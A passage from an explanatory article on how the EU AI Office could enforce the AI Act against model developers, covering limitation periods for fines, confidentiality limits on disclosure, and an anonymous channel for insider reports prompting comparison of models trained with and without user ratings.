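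Time limits are less of a problem. The Commission has five years to fine a developer for breaking the rules on models. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. If a developer gives a misleading answer in March 2027, the Commission could fine it until March 2032, or as late as March 2037 if it keeps investigating.

The public might learn little from a successful investigation, because the AI Office has to protect business secrets and can use the information it collects under its powers over products only for enforcing the AI Act. An American plaintiff who wanted GPT-4o's reward weights would probably still need to get them from OpenAI in discovery.

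Insiders could help the AI Office decide what to ask for. The office has opened a channel for anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to model developers, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. An engineer could use it to report that a company still has the version of a model it trained without user ratings. The AI Office could then order the company to keep that version and ask for replies to the same prompts from it and from the version trained with ratings.
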